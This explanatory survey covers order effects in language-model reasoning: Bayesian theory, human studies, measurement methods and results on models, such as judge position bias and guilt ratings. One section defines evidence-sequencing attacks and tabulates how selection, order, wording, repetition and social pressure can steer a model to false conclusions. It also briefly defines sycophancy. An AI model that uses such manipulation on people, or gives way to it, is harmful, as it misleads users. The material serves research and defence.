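# Order effects and evidence-sequencing attacks on language model reasoning

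## When should the order of evidence change a conclusion?

An order effect is a change in a language model's answer or confidence caused only by the order of its input. For example, a model shows an order effect of 20 percentage points if it puts the probability of a suspect's guilt at 70% when the alibi comes first in the case file and at 50% when the same alibi comes last. It is called a primacy effect when early material has extra influence and a recency effect when late material does. Psychologists have studied both in people since at least the 1940s. In language models, order effects are also a security problem, because someone who controls the order in which a model receives true information may be able to steer its conclusion without lying.

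Some order effects are sensible. "She took the pill and fell ill" and "she fell ill and took the pill" contain the same two facts, but a reader should draw different conclusions from them. So before calling an order effect an error, we need to know how the order should have affected the conclusion.

### What a model takes in, and what counts as its belief

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model answers from its context, which consists of the operator's instructions, any documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. At every turn the model works from the whole accumulated text, so a user who reorders evidence presented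 over several turns changes both where each item appears and what the model has already written about the items before it.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes tokens together with their positions, so it isn't guaranteed to give the same answer when two paragraphs swap places. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) contrasts this with an ideal statistical reasoner, whose predictions stay the same under any reordering that leaves the task unchanged.

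Here, "belief" means the answer a model gives for a claim, the probability it states, or the probability it assigns to the tokens of an answer such as "yes", without assuming an inner state. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) show models up to sixteen experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis, ask for a probability as the results accumulate, and treat that probability as the model's belief. They acknowledge that belief ordinarily means more than a single number, but they use one because it makes changes measurable.

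### Why order drops out of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard for how far evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to follow using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio.

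Suppose a claim starts at even odds, 1:1, and three independent items of evidence arrive with likelihood ratios of 4, 1/2 and 3. The final odds are 1 × 4 × 1/2 × 3 = 6, or 6:1, a probability of about 86%. All six orderings of the items give 6:1, because changing the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. The items contribute 1.386, −0.693 and 1.099 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm) to the log-odds, for a total of 1.792 in any order. Igoe and colleagues also measure the force of each experimental result by the change it makes in the log-odds, and state the resulting requirement that rearranging a fixed set of evidence should not change the result.

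However, only the final probability is independent of the order. Starting from even odds, likelihood ratios of 4, 1/2 and 3, applied in that order, give probabilities of 80%, 67% and 86%. In the order 1/2, 3, 4, they give 33%, 60% and 86%. Someone who demands a verdict after the first item gets opposite answers from the two sequences, and both are correct given the evidence so far. They differ because the order determines which evidence a reader who stops early has seen.

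Order should not change the conclusion even when pieces of evidence are dependent, as they usually are in practice. The order affects how much each piece adds to what came before, but not their combined weight. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. Whichever newspaper comes first contributes a factor of 4, and the other then contributes a factor of 1, so the product is 4 in either order.

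Such evidence is called exchangeable. Its order carries no information, so the correct conclusion is the same in every order. In probability theory, a sequence is exchangeable if every rearrangement of it is equally probable. Exchangeable items need not be independent. If two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with two red balls and one blue, the first draw changes the odds on the second. Yet "red then blue" has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and "blue then red" has probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

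Researchers sometimes know that a body of evidence is exchangeable because they designed it to be. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) gives the example of a randomised controlled trial, where the experimenters have designed out any dependence on the order of the patients. A prediction that changes when the patients' records are reordered is therefore wrong. The paper also derives a second requirement, the martingale property, which says that a system's present prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after each possible next observation, weighted by the probability it assigns to each observation. For example, a forecaster who says 60% today but expects to say 70% tomorrow, whatever happens in between, should say 70% now.

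When the evidence is exchangeable, a correct reasoner must reach the same conclusion whatever order the items arrive in. But a reasoner can pass a test of order independence and still weigh the items badly, as a program that answers 50% to everything would.

### How a simple updater comes to depend on order

An order effect needs no exotic cause. Consider an updater that holds a probability and, when an item arrives, moves a set fraction of the distance towards it. An item for the claim pulls towards 1 and an item against pulls towards 0. With *b* for the belief, *x* for the item's value and *a* for the fraction, the rule is

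new *b* = old *b* + *a* × (*x* − old *b*).

This looks reasonable, and it always moves in the right direction. Here is what it does with one item for and one item against, starting from 0.5:

| Fractions for first and second item | For, then against | Against, then for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 → 0.42 | 0.5 → 0.3 → 0.58 | Recency effect |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.64 | 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.36 | Primacy effect |
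| 1/2 and 1/3 | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.5 | No order effect |

In the first row, the second item reduces the weight of everything before it by 40%, so the first item's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The second item has a weight of 0.4, so it counts for more simply because it came later. In the second row, the updater responds strongly to the first item and weakly to the second. The first item keeps a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, against 0.2 for the second, and the two orders end 28 points apart, on opposite sides of even odds.

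The neutral case in the third row is delicate because it depends on exactly how the fractions shrink. Fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on produce a running average, which gives every item equal weight. With two items, an updater shows a primacy effect if its second fraction is smaller, relative to its first, than this schedule requires, and a recency effect if it is larger. A Bayesian needs no schedule, because each item adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the current belief.

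### When order carries information

When evidence is exchangeable, any order effect is a mistake. Order should change a conclusion when the order is itself evidence, or when an item's meaning depends on its neighbours. A rough check is to shuffle the items and ask whether the right answer changes. If it does, one can add the information lost in shuffling to the items, as a date or a label, and shuffle again.

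The clearest case is when the order of the evidence indicates the order of events. In "The nurse gave the injection. The patient's blood pressure collapsed," the injection looks like a possible cause. If the sentences are reversed, it looks like a treatment. If one sentence is marked 14:05 and the other 14:20, they can appear in either order without loss of information. The danger is inferring a chronology from an order that doesn't indicate one. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which posts mentioned a police officer near the beginning of the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack and his death later on. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't indicate the order of the deaths.

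The order of evidence should change a conclusion when a later item corrects an earlier one. If a museum's website lists its opening time as nine, and a notice dated March changes it to ten, the right answer is ten, not an average of the two. A strong recency effect is correct here because the later item replaces the earlier one, but it would not be correct if a second eyewitness merely contradicted the first.

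Cases in which the world changes are harder. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes the usual experiment on causal judgement, in which a cause raises the chance of an outcome in the first half of the trials and lowers it in the second half, so that the average effect is zero. Psychologists then count a final judgement that gives more weight to the second half as a recency effect. But giving the second half more weight is reasonable if the question is what the cause does now. It is an error only for someone who should be judging the whole period, or who knows that the relation was stable.

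The steps of an argument can also depend on their order. If the sentences "Let *n* be even. Then *n* squared is divisible by four" are reversed, "then" has nothing to refer to. The reversal doesn't change whether the conclusion is true, and a patient reader could put the steps back in place. A model's failure on the scrambled version may therefore reflect a limited ability to reassemble an argument rather than a bias towards early or late material.

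Finally, the order of evidence can reveal what its author thinks or wants. If a surgeon's reference opens with her punctuality and mentions her operating skills only in the last line, the hospital has reason to worry. It would not have that reason if software had sorted the sentences alphabetically. Similarly, a reader who learns that an opponent chose the order learns something about the opponent's aims and has reason to distrust the impression the order creates.

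### Order effects in people

In the best-known demonstration, from 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch read lists of traits aloud and asked for an impression of the person described. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults, while most of the second described someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch thought that listeners formed an impression from the opening words and interpreted the later words to fit it, so "impulsive" sounded like drive after "intelligent" and like instability after "envious". On this account, early items change the meaning of later ones rather than reducing their weight. Some listeners who reported no change of impression said they had waited for the whole list before forming one.

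Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested whether primacy effects like Asch's arise because listeners assume that a speaker puts the important things first. Some participants were told that a person had compiled the word list, and others that a computer had ordered it at random, in which case the order should carry no message. Five experiments with 2,882 people found a small primacy effect and no evidence that this assumption explained it. The effect may also be more typical of word lists than of everyday judgements. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) found that when participants judged people's actual behaviour over several situations, their overall impressions were more strongly associated with the later situations.

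Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model is meant to predict which order effect will appear. It treats the current belief as an anchor that each new item shifts. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, summarise the model's contrast effect, in which the higher the current belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. The fixed-fraction updater has this property. Its positive item raises the belief by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, and its negative item then lowers it by 0.28.

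It follows that mixed evidence should produce a strong recency effect, and evidence that all points one way should produce none. For example, if two items point the same way, and one closes 40% of the remaining distance to certainty and the other closes 20%, they leave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of it in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the recency effect for conflicting items. The effect grew when the items were further apart in value, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

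In the model, order effects also depend heavily on how people answer. For short, simple material, it predicts a recency effect when people revise their judgement after every item and a primacy effect when they judge once at the end. For complex material, such as a trial, it predicts recency either way, because people who cannot hold everything in mind fall back on updating as they go.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) tested order effects on 159 mock jurors, using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. The jurors saw four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who gave a judgement after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts also shifted. Jurors who judged only twice, once after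 each set of four, showed no reliable order effect, contrary to the model's prediction for complex cases. In a second experiment, 93 jurors saw the first set item by item and the second as a block. The averages were then 60.7% and 55.4%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who receive evidence in a block build one coherent story from it, and that the story depends little on the order in which its parts arrived.

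These results only partly support judging at the end. The step-by-step jurors' ratings roughly matched what Bayes' rule gives from the likelihoods they had stated for each item, so their order effect must have come largely from how strong they judged each item to be, or from small departures from Bayes' rule that accumulated over eight steps. The block jurors avoided the order effect but still missed the Bayesian figure. When the defence came last, they put guilt at 0.50, while their own stated likelihoods implied 0.63.

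An average order effect can also hide the fact that most people show none. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025), participants received four signals about which of two states was true, each signal being right with a probability of 0.6 or 0.8. Only a quarter to a third of participants showed order dependence, but their beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the one conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier. If the prior odds are even and each signal is right with a probability of 0.8, three signals for one state and one for the other should produce a 94% belief in the first state, whatever their order. Many of the order-dependent participants ended up favouring the wrong state.

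Sarnoff also tested whether a person's latest belief sums up everything they have seen, as a Bayesian's should, and found that it did not. People responded differently to the next signal when they had reached a probability step by step than when the experimenter had told them the same probability, and the beliefs they formed sequentially were generally more extreme. Most people showed this failure without the earlier one, so the two are separate.

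None of this automatically applies to language models. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, gave Asch-style trait lists to three models of the time. For GPT-4o, the direction of the order effect depended on the form of the question. When it saw both versions of a candidate side by side, it chose the one with the good traits first in 65.5% of 200 pairs. When it scored the versions separately, it mostly gave them equal marks, and where the marks differed it tended to favour the version with the good traits last. Researchers have since also given GPT models the juror's task of rating guilt.

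### Evidence-sequencing attacks and their ingredients

An evidence-sequencing attack arranges true or harmless inputs so that a model reaches a false belief or takes an unsafe action. The target claim is the claim the attacker wants the model to accept. The attacker needs control over only part of the context and no access to the model's internals. People can get that control by talking to the model, sending emails to an assistant that reads them, or publishing posts that a search tool will collect. Honest communicators also arrange their material, as when a teacher puts the easy case first, but an arrangement is an attack when it leads to something false or unsafe.

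In practice, such attacks mix several ingredients, and it matters which of them changes the conclusion. The earlier example, with ratios of 4, 1/2 and 3 and correct odds of 6:1, shows how the ingredients differ. The last column gives the odds for a reader who combines the evidence correctly but takes each item at face value. The ratios for wording and pressure are only illustrative.

| Ingredient | What the attacker does | Odds reached |
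|---|---|---|
| Selection | Leaves out the item with ratio 1/2 | 12:1 (92%) |
| Order | Moves the item with ratio 1/2 to a different place | 6:1 (86%) |
| Wording | Phrases the unfavourable item so mildly that it seems to have a ratio of 3/4 | 9:1 (90%) |
| Repetition | Presents the item with ratio 4 twice, as if from two sources | 24:1 (96%) |
| Social pressure | Adds "everyone here agrees", which the reader treats as evidence with ratio 3 | 18:1 (95%) |

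Order alone should not change a conclusion drawn from exchangeable evidence, so if it changes a model's answer, the model combined the items incorrectly. Selection can mislead even a reader who combines the items correctly, because doing so does not recover the missing ones. The reader can resist only by asking how the items were chosen. If an attacker can pick from thousands of posts and could have found three supportive ones whether or not the claim was true, those three are almost no evidence for the claim, and their joint likelihood ratio is close to 1. Attacks that use only true statements usually combine selection and order, so their success rates alone cannot show how much the order contributed.

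Repeated evidence can easily receive too much weight. A copy adds no information to the original, so its likelihood ratio should be 1, but a model can easily treat it as higher. Hu and colleagues cite research in which people judged statements more accurate after repetition, and they warn that several accounts derived from one inference can seem to corroborate each other.

Social pressure is the hardest influence to separate from evidence, because disagreement is sometimes evidence. An engineer who says "I measured it this morning and you are wrong" gives the model a reason to reconsider, while a user who asks "are you sure?" for the fourth time adds almost nothing to the first. Sycophancy is siding with the user against what the evidence or the model's own knowledge supports. A model can be sycophantic without showing any order effect, and it can show a large order effect when nobody is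 pressing it.

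## How is an order effect measured?

Researchers measure an order effect by reordering a model's input, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the answers change more than they do when the same prompt is repeated. They need this baseline because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Most systems pick each token partly at random, and users cannot always turn the randomness off.

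### The permutation test

Researchers usually measure an order effect with a permutation test, which here means rerunning questions with their evidence rearranged (statisticians use the same name for a significance test). The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose questions whose correct answer is the same in every order. Set membership is about as plain a case as there is. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but got it wrong when clubs and spades swapped places.
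2. Fix the wording, so that the versions differ only in where each piece stands.
3. Run every question in several orders. Five pieces of evidence have 120 possible orders, so testers usually take a sample or compare one order with its reverse.
4. Run each order more than once, to find how often the answer changes when the input doesn't. This is the sampling noise.
5. Compare the changes between orders with the changes between reruns.

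Suppose a model reads 200 case files and gives a verdict on each. When it reads the files again in the same order, 16 verdicts change (8%). When the testers reverse the order of the evidence, 40 change (20%). The order effect is the difference between the two rates, 12 percentage points.

With 200 files, the 20% change rate on reversal has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the 8% rate on the rerun has a margin of about 3.8. If the two sets of changes are unrelated, the margin on the difference is √(5.5² + 3.8²) ≈ 6.7 points, so the excess is between about 5 and 19 points. The margin is smaller if the same files tend to change in both comparisons. It drops to 4.5 points if all 16 files that changed on the rerun also changed on reversal. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, get their margins by resampling. They draw questions at random from their sample, with repeats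 allowed, recompute the result, and do this 10,000 times. They resample whole questions rather than single runs, which makes sense because runs of the same question are not independent.

For a given file, let *p* be the probability of a "guilty" verdict in one order and *q* the probability in the other. Two runs in the first order disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs in the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one run from each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The excess is the last probability minus the average of the first two, which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)². An excess of 12 points, averaged over files, could therefore mean that the verdict reverses completely in 12% of files, or that the probability of "guilty" shifts by 50 points in 48% of them, since 0.48 × 0.5² = 0.12.

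Testers should rerun both orders, because rerunning only one can hide an order effect. If a model says "guilty" 50% of the time in the original order and 90% in the reverse, half its verdicts change between orders on average. But half also change when testers rerun the original order. Because the two rates are equal, the order effect seems to be zero.

Comparing more than two orders increases the number of flips caused by random variation. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that read text and images, and counted a question as flipped if any of six orders produced a different answer. Under that rule, a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time, regardless of order, would still flip on 26% of questions. They therefore also ran a single order six times and subtracted the flip rate across those reruns. On one set of medical image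 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 10% across orders and 3% across reruns, and Gemini 3 Flash on 14% and 10%. Flash flipped more often, but Pro had the larger excess, 7 points against 4. They ran this control only on the two Gemini models, so the flip rates of the other 16 include an unknown amount of noise.

Getting the same results on reruns does not rule out an order effect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts but was also among the judges most biased by position. It gave nearly the same verdicts every time, partly because it kept favouring the same position. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that averaging repeated runs can leave a preference for the first position in place.

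### What the different measures capture

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the order changes. It is easy to understand and doesn't require knowing the right answers. However, it ignores the size of a change, so a move from 51% to 49% counts as a flip but a move from 95% to 55% does not. It also doesn't show the direction unless testers count primacy and recency effects separately. Studies of repeated pushback use other measures, such as the collapse rate, because pushback adds new text instead of rearranging the old.

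The difference in mean rating between the two orders, which was 19 points for Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step jurors, shows the direction and size of the effect. But if reversing the evidence raises half the ratings by 20 points and lowers the other half by 20, the shifts cancel out and the mean does not change.

A shift in log-odds expresses the change in a model's probability as an amount of evidence. Moving from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 nats of evidence, while moving from 98% to 99% takes 0.70, although the second change is ten times smaller in percentage points. Log-odds therefore reveal order effects in very confident models. They can also make a trivial change look large, and they become infinite at 0% and 100%, so testers have to cap them.

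When there are more than two possible answers, a divergence compares the whole set of probabilities. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the answers, where *p* and *q* are an answer's probabilities in the two orders. Suppose a model gives three suspects probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in one order and 60%, 10% and 30% in the other. The leading suspect and his probability stay the same, so there is no flip and no shift in his log-odds, but the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. A divergence doesn't show which suspect's probability rose or which order gave the better answer.

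Worst-order accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tested. It is the natural measure when an attacker can choose the order. *Set-LLM* (2025) reports that a version of Gemma 2B answered 55.2% of the questions in a school science test correctly in random orders, but 23.7% in adversarial ones. Noise also lowers this score. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly in any given order has only a 74% chance of answering it correctly in all six orders of a six-order test.

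A gap between the best and worst orders can arise by chance, because some order has to score lowest. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) therefore compared such gaps with the variation from drawing different inputs, and found that the gaps were larger. *Order Matters* (2025) uses a grid to separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples are selected. Each row is a set of worked examples for the prompt and each column is an order, so the spread in accuracy along the rows measures the effect of order, and the spread down the columns measures the effect of selection. The average standard deviation was 1.6 points for order and 2.6 for selection with Gemma 3 27B, and 2.3 for order and 2.0 for selection with GPT-5 Nano.

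### Equal accuracy, unequal order sensitivity

Average accuracy can hide all of this. Here are three imaginary models answering 100 yes-or-no questions in two orders:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Right only in the first order | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Right only in the second order | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
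| Flip rate | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Worst-order accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Model C's order effect would be easy to detect because its accuracy is 100% in one order and 60% in the other. Model B scores 80% in both orders, so detecting its order effect requires comparing its answers question by question.

Hanna and Feng found real cases of both patterns in multiple-choice tests. GPT-4.1 mini scored 81.8% on a general-knowledge test when it answered directly, and 81.6% when it wrote an answer before seeing the options and then matched it to one of them. But its flip rate was 20.3% with the first method and 12.6% with the second. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering only lowered its flip rate from 55% to 53%. But it made the model less like Model C and more like Model B, because the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct option fell from 5.6 points to 0.8.

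A method can also have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. In another of Hanna and Feng's methods, GPT-4.1 mini answered without seeing the options, and a text-similarity program picked the option closest to its answer. The order of the options could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy fell to 47%.

### Swapping the order in front of a judge

This kind of test suits language-model judges, which developers use to decide which of two texts is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (November 2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They held the summaries to a set length because the judges had tended to pick longer ones. Each of four judges then compared the resulting 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. A judge that picks the first summary both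 times has given contradictory verdicts, at least one of which is wrong, whichever summary is better.

When the judges had to choose, they changed their choice after the summaries were swapped in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a strong primacy effect, picking whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. With the article last, it showed a recency effect, and the figures were 7% and 26%.

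Zarei and colleagues also reran identical prompts for 50 of the articles, in the layout with the article last. Subtracting the changes on reruns gives a rough estimate of the excess due to order:

| Judge | Flips when the summaries swap | Changes on an identical rerun | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 1.6% | 44.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 12.8% | 35.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7% | 4.1% | 28.6 points |
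| GPT-OSS-120b | 23.7% | 14.9% | 8.8 points |

GPT-5-mini flips most often, but GPT-4o-mini has the largest order effect. GPT-OSS-120b's noise alone would produce most of its flips.

By itself, letting the judge answer "equal" when it can't tell two summaries apart mostly changed the kind of inconsistency. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's full reversals fell from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8%. But in another 26.4% it answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. Across the eight combinations of judge and layout, full reversals fell in seven, while total disagreement rose in six.

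A judge could also avoid all disagreement between orders by always answering "equal", which would make it useless. Zarei and colleagues therefore report how often the same summary wins in both orders. When GPT-4o-mini judged qualities such as fluency separately, its disagreement fell from 82% to 36% if it analysed each summary first and could answer "equal". But the same summary won in both orders in only 9% of comparisons.

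### Comparison with an ideal updater

In addition to reordering the evidence, researchers need a reference that combines it correctly to judge which order gave the better answer and whether any order gave a good one.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models with a game about invented proteins. The model must use the results of experiments to work out which of eight classes a protein belongs to. The rules give the probability of each result for each class, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of every class after any set of results. Filbry and colleagues call this calculation the oracle, and measure the KL divergence between its probabilities and the model's. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models they tested were far from the oracle after a few experiments. The three that could reason came close when they did. In a harder version, where the probabilities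 have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close only when it could run code.

To isolate the effect of order, testers would have to shuffle the results and see whether the model's probabilities change. A model that matches the oracle in every order has no order effect, but a mismatch may only reflect bad arithmetic.

Often no external source gives the correct probabilities. In a second game, Twenty Questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal and built the oracle from those figures. Qiao and Lagnado did much the same with their jurors' stated likelihoods. This method tests whether beliefs follow from the model's own assumptions, which may be wrong.

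In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) compared language models against a Gaussian process, a statistical method that starts with a range of possible curves and narrows it by Bayes' rule as data points arrive, giving a prediction and an uncertainty everywhere along the curve. Both received the same points on an unknown curve, with the most informative points first, the least informative first, or in random order. The order changed the Gaussian process's intermediate states but never its final one, whereas the language models could finish with different predictions. The models' confidence also tended to dip and then recover, and the dip came earlier when the informative points came first.

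The Gaussian process's predictions of the curve may be wrong, because they depend on assumptions about how smooth it is. The process is useful here because those assumptions stay fixed, so any difference between its final states would have to come from the data.

### A formal treatment of yes-or-no decisions

*Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for yes-or-no decisions based on several passages of evidence, such as whether the passages support a claim. The model gives "yes" a probability *q*, which can vary with the order of the passages. The dispersion is the average distance between *q* and its mean over all orders. If three orders give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the dispersion is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.13.

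Their main theorem limits the dispersion using the largest change in log-odds that each passage can cause by moving down one place from each position. The dispersion is at most a quarter of the sum of these changes over all positions and passages. The factor of a quarter appears because a small change in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter as much, and this maximum occurs when the probability is 50%.

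How fast this limit grows with the number of passages depends on how quickly the effect of a one-place move shrinks further down the list. Suppose that moving down one place from place *t* can change the log-odds by 0.2/*t*, summed over the passages. The total over all places is 0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. The limit on the dispersion is 0.14 for 10 passages and 0.23 for 60. If the effect shrinks faster, for example as 1/*t*², the limit levels off.

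Chlon and colleagues tested 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages each, presenting the passages in 16 different orders, and report that dispersion grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. The slopes for their two small models need caution. The Qwen2-7B slope implies that dispersion rose by 1.13 between 3 and 60 passages, but the dispersion of a probability cannot exceed 0.5. The results for larger models are more plausible, and they show why it matters whether dispersion is measured in probability or log-odds. For Llama 3.3 70B, dispersion rose over that range by only about 1.4 percentage points in probability, but by 0.73 nats in log-odds. The model was still sensitive to order, but its probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they barely changed.

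The framework also includes a rule for when to answer. It takes the lowest probability of a correct answer in any order and calculates how many nats it would take to raise that to a target, such as 95%. The system answers only if the "information budget", the average divergence between the correct verdict and the model's probabilities, is at least that large. A budget of 2.0 nats is enough if the lowest probability is 10%, which requires 1.99 nats, but not if it is 2%, which requires 3.52.

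On 528 held-out questions, a specially trained model using this rule declined to answer 24%, and at most 0.7% of its answers counted as hallucinations. But calculating the budget requires the correct verdict, which this test took from the answer key. In practice, the verdict would have to come from a source such as a database or a software test. The result therefore doesn't show that a system can detect its own errors from disagreement between orders alone.

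The framework applies only to exchangeable evidence. Chlon and colleagues exclude tasks in which the order carries meaning, as it does in a recipe.

### What can be mistaken for an order effect

Test questions often refer to the order of their contents. Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one image test because they mentioned the images' positions, as in "the second picture". In multiple-choice tests, the option "all of the above" changes its meaning when it moves to the top. Hanna and Feng found options of this type in 78 of 1,140 questions. When such an option was correct, it was nearly always in the last position. As a result, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to do worse on questions whose answer was in that position, even when it was shown one option at a time, without positions.

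Rearranging a text can also force changes in its wording. A paragraph that begins "However" or "The other witness" no longer makes sense at the start, and rewriting it adds a second difference between the versions. Even small differences in wording can change verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues added the "equal" option to their instructions, 10% to 24% of verdicts switched from one summary to the other, not counting "equal" verdicts. The 24% was for GPT-4o-mini with the article last, where under 3% of verdicts changed when the instructions stayed the same.

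A preference for certain option labels can also look like an order effect. A model that tends to answer "A" will seem to have a primacy effect if option A always comes first. Testers can separate the two by moving the labels independently of the options, for instance by labelling the options D, C, B, A from first to last. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a comparison of 41 models, which suggests that the two problems need different measures. The flip rate was related to accuracy and to how uncertain the models were, while uneven use of the labels was related to a prior preference for some of them.

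Finally, the result can depend on how the model's belief is measured. A model's stated confidence may differ from the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, and both may differ from how often it gives that answer. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models for their confidence as medical evidence arrived. A model that is 90% confident might be expected to change its answer about 10% of the time, but flip rates were 9 to 62 points higher than the stated confidence implied. Lei and Cooper found that when a model predicted many points of a curve in one reply, it could assign high probabilities to its tokens and still produce quite different curves from run to run. A test that uses stated confidence in one order and token probabilities in another could therefore show an order effect that doesn't exist.

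## How much does order change what models conclude from a single prompt?

Reordering the same evidence can shift a model's judgement by a fifth of the rating scale or hardly at all. Models often show a recency effect when they weigh evidence for and against a single claim, and a primacy effect when they choose between alternatives, but both patterns have exceptions.

### Guilt ratings in six criminal cases

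Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case opened with the charges, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part in either order. The model rated the probability of guilt from 1 ("definitely innocent") to 10 ("definitely guilty"). It gave a rating only at the end in about half the trials, and also after the first part in the others.

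Each model completed 720 trials, all in separate conversations. The comparison group was 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople, who had given 715 final ratings of the same cases in an earlier experiment. The table shows the average final ratings. The order effect is the rating with the incriminating part last minus the rating with it first.

| | Ratings given | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Order effect |
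|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

All six differences are recency effects. The largest, 1.80 points, is a fifth of the scale's range.

The smallest figure, 0.23 for GPT-5.2, could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 0.25, because some defendants look much guiltier than others and random assignment gave each condition a slightly different mix of cases. Averaging over the two procedures gives more reliable estimates of about 1.5 for GPT-4o, 0.4 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for people. Bessis and colleagues found a significant recency effect in all three groups after allowing for differences between cases.

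Asking for an early rating increased the order effect in all three groups, but in different ways. It made people respond more strongly to whatever came last, so their final ratings fell by 0.54 when the exonerating part was last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating part was. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27, so the extra question alone made the defendant seem guiltier. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part came last and hardly changed in the other order. The models may have been reacting to their own first rating or to having to respond twice. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing the first rating with a question unrelated to guilt.

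The human result differs from Qiao and Lagnado's. Their jurors also judged once after each block of evidence, but showed no reliable order effect.

The researchers also tried three alternative system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the case. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, one to take its time and reason carefully, and one to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. The prompt to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, and the other two made no reliable difference. The justification prompt increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and the other two made no reliable difference. No prompt eliminated the order effect in either model.

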